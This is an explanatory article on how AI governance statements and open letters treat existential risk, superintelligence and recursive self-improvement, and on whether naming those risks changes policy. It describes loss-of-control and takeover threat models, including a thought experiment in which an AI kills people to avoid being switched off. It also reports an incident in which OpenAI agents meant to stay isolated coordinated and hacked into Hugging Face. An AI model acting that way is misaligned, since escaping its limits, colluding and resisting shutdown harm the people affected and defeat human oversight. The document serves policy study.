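# Existential risk in AI governance statements, and whether naming it helps policy

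## What do existential risk, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement mean?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. A governance statement is a public text about how people should develop or control AI. It may be a set of principles, an open letter, a declaration, a company policy or a law. Some statements name the danger to humanity, others refer to "catastrophic" or "systemic" risk, and many mention no such risk.

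People who want rules for AI disagree about which wording helps their case. Some think lawmakers will act only if told plainly that everyone could die. Others worry that this sounds like science fiction, or accept the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Testing either view requires distinguishing existential risk, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, which writers on AI often conflate although none of these ideas depends on the others.

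### Existential, extinction, catastrophic and systemic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) changed the first part to "premature" extinction and the second to the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Because of the word "desirable", a civilisation that lasted a million years under a tyranny nobody could overthrow would still have lost its potential under this definition. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on a site for AI safety research, accordingly gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction.

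Extinction risk is the part of existential risk in which everyone dies. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the emerging-technology think tank IEET, observes that the literature more often uses "existential risk" to mean human extinction alone, and that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did so on its website. So a politician who calls AI an existential risk may mean Bostrom's broad category or only extinction.

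Under a strict reading of Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", it would not be an existential catastrophe if machines replaced people and went on to do something worthwhile. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "humanity" instead, as do the philosopher Toby Ord and most public debate.

Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction. For example, a terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen that kills a hundred thousand people before doctors contain it, but humanity would recover. Lawmakers often define catastrophic risk by the number of deaths or the amount of damage. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. An example would be a flaw in one such model that disrupts hospitals and banks in several countries at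 once because they all rely on it, even if nobody dies.

Kasirzadeh separates four senses of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the loss. To illustrate the last, she describes a chatbot with a 1 per cent chance of giving wrong medical advice, at an average liability of $500,000, for an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. A minister who declares that AI "poses an existential risk" has named an event without giving its probability.

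### One decisive event or many smaller harms

The usual picture of an AI catastrophe has a single turning point, when a system far more intelligent than people escapes their control. Soon afterwards, humanity is dead or powerless. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis. She quotes Ord, whose definition treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

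Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up over the years and weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks. Eventually an event that a sounder society might have survived triggers a collapse with no recovery. She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, faked images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

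None of these harms would end civilisation on its own. The danger comes from how they interact, which Kasirzadeh traces using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through the connections between economic, political and military systems. Feedback loops amplify it, and past some threshold the whole system abruptly changes state. She compares this to climate change, where each emission looks minor.

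MISTER is a thought experiment that makes the gradual route understandable but doesn't estimate how probable it is, and Kasirzadeh leaves the question of where the thresholds lie to other work. Still, if she is right, a law against mass surveillance might reduce existential risk without mentioning extinction, and people who worry about present harms and people who worry about the end of humanity partly disagree about how the same catastrophe could happen. But if any harm might count as an early contribution to collapse, the word "existential" no longer distinguishes some risks from others. Kasirzadeh reduces this problem by confining her claim to social risks of critical significance.

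### Superintelligence and Good's argument

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) roughly describes it as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Since September 2026, the US government has used "super intelligence" more broadly, to mean all AI.

Recursive self-improvement means that each generation of AI systems helps to build a more capable one. Usage varies here too, so people who agree on the facts can disagree on whether it has begun. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "We are not there yet". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies it to a loop that already operates, because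 AI companies use AI in their research, and distinguishes this from a loop strong enough to keep accelerating without more computing hardware or human staff. The loop can run through AI agents, people and automated tests together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and need not be one program that rewrites its own code.

The classic argument that recursive self-improvement leads to superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (some bibliographies date it to 1966). The argument is only a few sentences long, and each step rests on an assumption.

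Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This assumes that intelligence can be compared between people and machines. Chalmers concedes that intelligence may not be a single thing, but argues that the case for an intelligence explosion also works with any ability, such as programming skill, that helps its owner build systems with more of that ability. The explosion would then extend only to abilities that rise along with programming skill. Chalmers thinks it more plausible that scientific skill would rise with it than that the capacity to be happy would.

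The next step is that somebody builds the machine. Good thought this would more likely than not happen in the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). He was wrong about the date, but the argument does not depend on it. According to Chalmers, this step requires people to reach human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data, seems to qualify, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

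Good then argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine will be better at that than any person. Since people designed it, it can design a better machine than itself. This assumes that thinking is what limits design. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists other limits: computing power for experiments, data to train on, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time. A training run can last three months or more, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for it to finish.

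In recursive self-improvement, a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one, and so on. Chalmers regards the proportionality thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument that this leads to an intelligence explosion. The thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a multiple Chalmers uses for illustration. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, the forty-ninth passes that mark, because 1.1 to the power of 49 is about 107. If the gains instead halve each time, as in Chalmers's own counterexample, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent, the total gain levels off at about 21 per cent, and recursive self-improvement continues without an intelligence explosion.

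Chan and colleagues discuss a modern counterpart of this question, a quantity called r, the returns to research effort. It measures whether, once AI does all the research, growth in the automated workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of making discoveries. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates as long as r stays above 1. They cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r held at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This gives Good some support, but the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models, and they assume full automation, which nobody has achieved. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are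 likely approaching it.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, moving from what the machines could do to what will happen. Chalmers is more careful and adds "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Governance could provide active prevention. For example, a treaty that forbids AI from designing AI would be a defeater, and nothing in the argument shows that it would fail. "Explosion" also implies speed, and Chalmers needs a further premise for that, namely that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

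Good ends by saying that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. People who quote the line usually leave out this condition, as Gizmodo notes, and Chalmers does too. Leaving it out turns the line into a promise, when Good's claim depends on a problem he had not solved.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how much AI now contributes to AI research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according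 to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, though METR called that figure uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why the three ideas are independent

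Good's argument contains no premise about the machines' goals or whom they would hurt. The first sentence of his article presents superintelligence as necessary for human survival: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

The argument from superintelligence to extinction needs further premises, and Kasirzadeh sets out the usual two. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different goals call for the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment combines the two. In it, a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips has no malice towards people, but kills them so that they cannot switch it off and turns their bodies into paperclips. Someone who rejects either thesis can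 expect superintelligence and see no particular reason to expect extinction.

Existential risk does not require superintelligence either; MISTER, for example, has none. A writer can warn that AI may end humanity without saying how, so people with incompatible ideas of how it would happen can all sign the same statement. Recursive self-improvement can peter out, as in the example of halving gains, and human researchers alone could in principle build superintelligence without it. Even an intelligence explosion could have different outcomes. Chan and colleagues expect that it could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. They also warn that people could lose control of AI, which at the extreme could marginalise humanity or drive it extinct, and that a state or company could use a large lead in AI to escape every check on its power. In that last case, a very small number of people would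 still control the AI.

Readers can therefore sort the sentences in a governance statement by the object, harm, likelihood and remedy each one names. Here are five invented examples.

| Sentence | Object | Harm | Likelihood | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence will probably arrive within ten years, and our country should build it first." | Superintelligence | None | "Probably", but of arrival | None; it urges a race |
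| "AI could wipe out humanity." | AI in general | Extinction | "Could" | None |
| "Companies must test their most capable models for help with biological weapons before release." | The most capable models | Catastrophic (weapons) | None | Testing before release |
| "There is a one in ten chance that AI which designs its own successors will escape our control, so we need a treaty against it." | Recursive self-improvement | Loss of control | One in ten | A treaty |
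| "Surveillance and fake news are wearing down democracy, and one day it may be beyond repair." | Present uses of AI | Permanent loss of democracy | "May" | None |

A search for "existential" or "extinction" would miss all five sentences, although one describes everyone dying and the one about democracy comes close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. Only the sentence about the treaty fills all four columns, with both a danger and an answer to it. The danger it describes is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and it doesn't say whether anyone dies. The sentence about weapons tests mentions neither superintelligence nor the end of humanity, and it is the easiest of the five to turn into a rule.

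### Two kinds of framing

Framing is choosing which aspects of an issue to stress and which words to use. The term covers two practices with different effects.

Equivalency framing means expressing the same fact in different words. For example, "there is a 95 per cent chance that humanity survives AI" and "there is a 5 per cent chance that humanity does not survive AI" contain the same information. If people who read one version want stricter rules than people who read the other, the wording alone caused the difference.

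Emphasis framing means stressing a different fact. A campaigner may warn one audience about extinction and another about faked videos. Both warnings may be true, and a listener may have good reason to find one more alarming. Most disputes over whether to name existential risk concern emphasis. Replacing "extinction" with "catastrophe" changes the claim as well as softening the wording, because by the definitions above humanity recovers from a catastrophe. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of naming extinction would have to keep the object, the likelihood and the remedy the same in both versions. Otherwise readers may be responding to one of those differences, such as a treaty proposed in only one version.

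Framing can also change salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. Someone may agree that AI could end humanity but still vote based on rents and hospitals.

### Five steps of policy uptake

Policy uptake is how far an idea gets in government. It has five steps, illustrated here by a proposal to bar companies from letting an AI system train its own successor without human approval.

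1. Attention: a parliamentary committee holds a hearing on the proposal.
2. Public endorsement: fifty members of parliament sign a letter in favour of it.
3. Official text: the government includes it in a national strategy, which binds nobody.
4. Binding rule: parliament passes it as law.
5. Enforcement: a regulator inspects a company and fines it, or halts the training.

Governments can skip steps in the policy process, and ideas often stall partway through it. Holding a hearing is easy, while fining a powerful company antagonizes it, so the fact that an idea got attention is weak evidence about whether enforcement will follow.

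A law that follows a public warning may have other causes. Suppose three hundred scientists publish a warning in May and parliament passes a law in November. The warning may have persuaded parliament, but a shared cause could also explain both events. For example, Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were meant to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation, coordinated with one another and hacked into the company Hugging Face. Such an incident could alarm scientists and legislators separately. The law may also have been in preparation long before May, since bills take time to draft. The bill could even have influenced the warning, if the scientists chose May because they knew it was coming. People are also more likely to remember an open letter if a law followed it.

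Better evidence would be a draft that changed after the warning in the direction the scientists had asked for, or a comparable country where the same incident occurred without a published warning. Experiments can provide stronger evidence about public opinion because researchers can randomly assign which message people read, but they can't randomly assign laws to countries.

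## How did the early AI principles treat these dangers?

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and advocacy groups published dozens of sets of principles for AI. The Asilomar AI Principles (2017) stand out because they name existential risk, recursive self-improvement and superintelligence, each in its own sentence.

### How the Asilomar principles came about

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme large-scale risks, held a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference's principles were developed. The organisers reviewed reports on AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and drafted principles from the views that overlapped. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft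 heavily. At the conference, small groups debated the draft, proposed new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90 per cent of attendees.

A threshold that high favours statements that few people could object to. It also measures agreement only among attendees of a conference run by an institute already worried about extreme risks. In Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, the ethicist Patrick Lin, who attended, described the event as setting standards for a field with "no cohesive identity".

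### The five longer-term issues

The final text of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has sections on research, on ethics and values, and on "longer-term issues" (principles 19 to 23).

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", reads "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions" about "upper limits on future AI capabilities". It recommends an attitude but no action, and it doesn't predict superhuman AI. Signatories interpreted it very differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer security researcher, compared it to cryptography, where designers prepare for the worst case, and wanted people to assume that AI will become as capable as possible. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the sentence but disliked what he thought it implied, that superhuman AI might arrive very soon. He called that worry a distraction from job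 losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill. At least one signatory therefore supported the distraction hypothesis, so a signature is poor evidence that someone feared for humanity's survival.

Under Principle 20, "Importance", people should plan for advanced AI and manage it "with commensurate care and resources", because it might profoundly change the history of life, for better or worse. Nobody has measured how profound that change would be, so the word "commensurate" doesn't establish how much care is enough.

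Principle 21 of the Asilomar AI Principles requires planning and mitigation for the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. Expected impact is probability multiplied by loss, but the principle gives no probability, so people can sign it in good faith while disagreeing about how much effort it requires. If a signatory thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive today, the expected loss is 80 million lives, which would justify an enormous effort. Another signatory who puts the chance at one in a billion would expect a loss of eight lives and could honour the principle by doing almost nothing. The principle also doesn't specify who should do the planning.

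Under Principle 22, "AI systems designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The principle permits such systems and doesn't list the measures. It also covers only systems "designed" to improve or replicate themselves. A coding assistant that engineers use to build the next model wasn't necessarily designed to improve itself, so the loop of people and AI tools that METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 could fall outside the principle.

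The last principle, "Common Good", states that developers should build superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not a single country or organisation. OpenAI made a similar promise to benefit all humanity in its Charter a year later. The principle restricts who should benefit, but a company could meet that condition and still lose control of what it had built. It also does not rule out building superintelligence, whereas by 2025 the same institute was calling for a prohibition.

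Only three of the 23 principles use the word "must". One protects people's liberty when AI processes their personal data, and the others are principle 21, on existential risk, and principle 22, on recursive self-improvement. The drafters therefore used some of their firmest language for these two dangers, but attached it to duties that nobody could check. None of the five principles contains the plain statement that AI could kill everyone.

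### Beijing, the OECD and UNESCO

Two other influential sets of principles came out in May 2019. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, adopted its principles on 22 May, and a group of Chinese institutions released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*. The endorsers included Peking University, Tsinghua University and an industry league whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). The last item in the principles, "Long-term Planning", mentions superintelligence once, alongside artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It recommends continuous research on their potential risks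 and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. The words "existential" and "self-improvement" don't appear. Elsewhere the principles call for AI systems to be controllable and for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". These recommendations address loss of control and reckless competition but don't describe how bad either could get.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first standard on AI agreed between governments. More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society did the preparatory work in four meetings. The Recommendation mentions none of the three ideas. It covers growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability, and asks that AI systems pose no "unreasonable" safety risks.

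When ministers revised the text in May 2024, they added that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", so that people can safely override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This addresses loss of control, though it would apply equally to a faulty hospital scheduling program. It is also more specific than anything in the longer-term Asilomar principles, because an inspector could ask a company to show that it can shut a system down.

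UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which 193 countries adopted, doesn't mention existential risk, recursive self-improvement or superintelligence. Its closest provision is that people should make the final decision when the effects are irreversible or a matter of life and death.

| Text | Existential risk | Recursive self-improvement | Superintelligence | Nearest other provision |
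|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (2017) | Named; planning and mitigation | Named; strict controls | Named; must benefit everyone | Human control over what to delegate |
| Beijing (2019) | Absent | Absent | Named once; research on risks | Controllability; avoiding a malicious race |
| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Override, repair and decommissioning (since 2024) |
| UNESCO (2021) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Human decision on irreversible or life-and-death matters |

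### What larger samples show

These four texts are a small sample, and researchers have compared many more. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) sorted the contents of 84 documents by hand into eleven ethical principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, while justice and fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy each appeared in more than half. Jessica Fjeld, who led a similar review at Harvard, also noted the convergence on general themes in the Berkman Klein Center's *Can AI Be Virtuous* (2020).

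Existential risk isn't one of the eleven categories. A warning about extinction would count as "avoidance of harm", as would a warning about leaked medical records, so the totals can't show how many of the 84 documents mention extinction.

Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compared a smaller set of 22 guidelines and looked for omissions as well as overlaps. Privacy, fairness and accountability each appeared in about 80 per cent of them. Hagendorff listed AGI among the missing subjects. He thought the omission was defensible because the technology was speculative, but acknowledged that many AI researchers took the danger seriously. His claim that the guidelines didn't discuss AGI is too strong, since his sample included the Asilomar principles, which do.

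A search for words can err in both directions. It would miss the OECD's provision on decommissioning, which bears on loss of control, and it would count the Asilomar principles as a warning about existential risk, when Weld signed them while rejecting that worry. Discourse analysis tries to avoid this by reading a few texts closely for their assumptions. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, chose one manifesto from each of three camps:

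- *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence would wipe out humanity
- *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go faster
- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities

They ask of each text what future it describes, who wins and loses in it, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much say people have in the outcome. They conclude that all three camps treat AI's path as largely predetermined, and that this narrows the range of policies that seem possible.

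Oldenburg and Papyshev's own reading gives some reason to doubt this. MIRI calls for an international halt or strict limits, which would be pointless if the path were fixed, and DAIR holds that communities can refuse harmful systems. Because the study uses one prominent text per camp, its results describe three organisations better than three movements. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their work a snapshot, and it doesn't trace any of the three narratives into a particular law, so its finding that such narratives have the "potential" to enter policy is a hypothesis.

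Government texts are closer to policy. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also examined the national AI strategies or frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union's strategy. They read each document in full, because the collection was too small and varied for a computer to sort reliably, and graded the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and institutional detail.

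All fourteen strategies scored "high" on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored "high", six strategies fell in the middle, and six scored "low". The safety grade covers ethics and risk management in general, so a strategy can score "high" without addressing existential risk. Most of the risks that governments discussed were already present, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to what they call structural risks, which include extreme concentration of power and advanced systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

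The grades also depend on which documents a researcher picks. Ethiopia's strategy scored "med-high" on safety, but the country's speeches and press releases scored "low". Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to include aspirations that a government can't carry out, and that their own collection omits some material because of language barriers.

### Why most principles are silent

The simplest explanation is that drafters write about what they already care about. The Future of Life Institute, which exists to reduce extreme risks, produced the first draft of the Asilomar principles. The OECD wanted to encourage innovation and trust. Hagendorff similarly points to the drafters' professions, arguing that most guidelines came from people with computer science backgrounds, who were less inclined than philosophers to speculate about AGI. The Asilomar principles don't fit his explanation well,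 since more than 1,200 AI researchers had endorsed them by March 2018.

Iluobe and Selvan consider whether African governments see safety as a luxury that poorer countries put off until they have dealt with health, schools and electricity. They find this explanation incomplete, because disinformation and surveillance are already causing harm in Africa, and because large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. Their first objection bears less on existential risk than on present harms, since a minister might well worry about a faked video before an election but regard extinction as remote.

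Scepticism surely played a part too, but Weld's example shows that a sceptic may accept a sentence about superhuman AI if it is cautious enough.

When many governments must approve a text, they may also cut whatever any one of them finds embarrassing or far-fetched. This may have happened at UNESCO, which has 193 member countries. But without records of what negotiators proposed and struck out, it is hard to tell whether a missing subject was vetoed or never raised.

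The early date of the OECD's 2019 principles can't fully explain why they left out existential risk, because the 2024 revision left it out too. By then, chatbots were in wide use and leading AI scientists had publicly warned of extinction. OECD (2024), a report on how countries had applied the principles, records that officials sent governments a questionnaire in December 2023 asking about the main risks of advanced AI. The revision that followed dealt with disinformation, misuse, the environment and the ability to override a system.

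The OECD principles spread even though they didn't mention existential risk. According to the same report, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. But this is uptake of a definition, and the OECD, as an organisation of governments, has routes into law that a conference of researchers like Asilomar lacks. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that leaving out existential risk caused the OECD's success.

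### California endorses the Asilomar principles

In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution to endorse all 23 Asilomar principles. Its early backers were the Future of Life Institute and MIRI. Kiley told Nick-Kearney, in *Kiley*, that he wanted to start a conversation and put AI "on people's radar" because he expected it to shake almost every area of policy.

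LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists 52 Democrats, 20 Republicans and one independent as sponsors of the resolution, which the Senate passed by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August. Politicians of both parties supported a text that names existential risk, which suggests that the term needn't prevent agreement.

It was an easy vote, however. In California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), lawmakers express support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and for public policy. Their only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. Their preamble mentions speech recognition, self-driving cars and disruption to medicine and law, but existential risk appears only in the Asilomar text they reproduce. Kiley's public case for the measure was about shared values, California's competitive edge and spreading the benefits of AI. In *State of California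 Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute celebrated the vote as historic but conceded that the principles create no enforceable rules. Of the five steps of policy uptake, this vote counts as public endorsement, recorded in a non-binding official text.

The California Legislature passed another resolution, *Artificial intelligence* (2019), which urged the president and Congress to set up an AI advisory committee and adopt a comprehensive policy. It had a different author, and nothing in its summary ties it to Asilomar.

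A clearer test came in June 2023, when Assembly member Hoover introduced an almost identical copy of Kiley's resolution. Two weeks earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The committee's briefing for members, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), quotes that statement but says the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat". It also reprints principle 21, which contains the words "existential risks". The analyst may have meant only that the principles contain no direct warning of extinction, but the phrase had still made so little impression that a careful reader could treat the subject as missing.

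The briefing also lists the other AI bills of that session, which proposed an inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems, a state office for AI, rules for automated decision tools, and a working group to recommend a legal definition of AI. None of the bills on the list was about self-improving AI, for which California had endorsed "strict safety and control measures" five years earlier.

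The Assembly adopted Hoover's resolution by 74 votes to 0. On 23 August 2023, the Senate referred it to the judiciary committee, where it died, according to CalMatters' *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). On the same day, the state filed a different resolution that both houses had adopted, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023). It committed lawmakers to President Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", whose five principles cover safe and effective systems, discrimination, data privacy, explanations, and access to a human alternative. Lawmakers may have found these present-day concerns easier to act on. But Democrats dominated the legislature and supplied 61 of that resolution's 65 sponsors, so loyalty to a Democratic president could explain its success just as well.

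## What do the open letters choose to name?

Endorsing the Asilomar principles did not require anyone to act. Open letters usually address someone specific, such as AI companies or the US government, and most ask for an action. Campaigners and AI company employees published seven prominent letters and statements between March 2023 and September 2026. These differ in the danger they name, what they request, and who signed them.

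The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, published the earliest letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories call on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

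In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are limits that nobody may cross under any circumstances. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The same institute organised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which lists 33 principles on topics ranging from superintelligence to chatbots for children.

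Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. In September, CeSIA and The Future Society joined the nonprofit AI Safety Connect in its *Statement on RSI 2026*, which addresses recursive self-improvement (RSI).

| Text | Danger named | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control, machines that replace people, propaganda, lost jobs | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 (3 August 2026) |
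| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Make it a global priority | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and leading AI scientists |
| Red Lines, September 2025 | Loss of control, engineered pandemics, disinformation, unemployment, rights violations | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations (30 July 2026) |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence; extinction in the introduction only | A prohibition until two conditions hold | 71,390 (26 July 2026) |
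| Pro-Human, March 2026 | Replacement of people, concentrated power, superintelligence, self-improvement | 33 principles, including the 2025 prohibition | 908 people and 313 organisations (2026) |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Automated AI research that outruns control | US support for developing tools to pace it | 1,324 employees (2 August 2026) |
| RSI statement, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement, loss of control, systemic risks | Limits, with an independently verified threshold | 22 organisations and 9 people (28 September 2026) |

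The totals are a poor measure of support because the organisers set different rules about who may sign. Anyone can sign the pause letter, while the Red Lines organisers review each submission and invite only people and organisations of "significant standing or achievement". The figure for the superintelligence statement is also in doubt. It includes 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and eight days later the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures for the same statement on another of its websites.

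### Naming a harm or making a demand

Suppose a hundred scientists all believe that AI could kill everyone. Forty of them want a treaty, thirty want compulsory safety tests, and thirty want more research and no new rules. All hundred can sign a sentence about extinction, but perhaps only forty will sign a call for a treaty. A minister who reads the extinction statement learns that scientists are worried but still has to work out what to do. The call for a treaty has fewer names, but it gives the minister a policy to propose.

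The two texts of 2023 fit this pattern in part. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the CAIS statement but not the pause letter. But its early supporters included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, along with Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Fortune (2023) reported. So the demand lost the letter some important signatories, though tens of thousands of other people signed it.

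Those three may have stayed away because a pause would have applied directly to them, rather than because they disagreed about remedies, since the organisers said it covered a very small group of developers. They might have signed an equally specific demand that put the burden on someone else.

The pause letter also proposed measures that governments could enact. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't stop quickly. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic content, and liability for harm. The CAIS sentence proposes no measures, though a government can repeat it in a declaration without committing to any policy. Even so, none of the major AI companies stopped after the pause letter, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, and Musk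 was quietly founding his own AI company at the time.

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute tried to make a firm demand that a wide coalition could sign. Its statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. People who want superintelligence in ten years under good controls can sign it, and so can people who never want it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

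The signatories included the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the Democratic foreign policy expert Susan Rice, Prince Harry, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of all the major US developers but did not expect them to sign. The conditions therefore made the demand acceptable to people with very different politics, though probably not to the companies it would bind.

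The same conditions make the prohibition harder to put into law. If 70 per cent of AI researchers in a survey thought a planned system was controllable, it is unclear whether that would be a broad consensus. The statement doesn't name a body to decide, and "strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament. A legislature that adopted the text would have to settle these questions, and might well lose some signatories' support in doing so.

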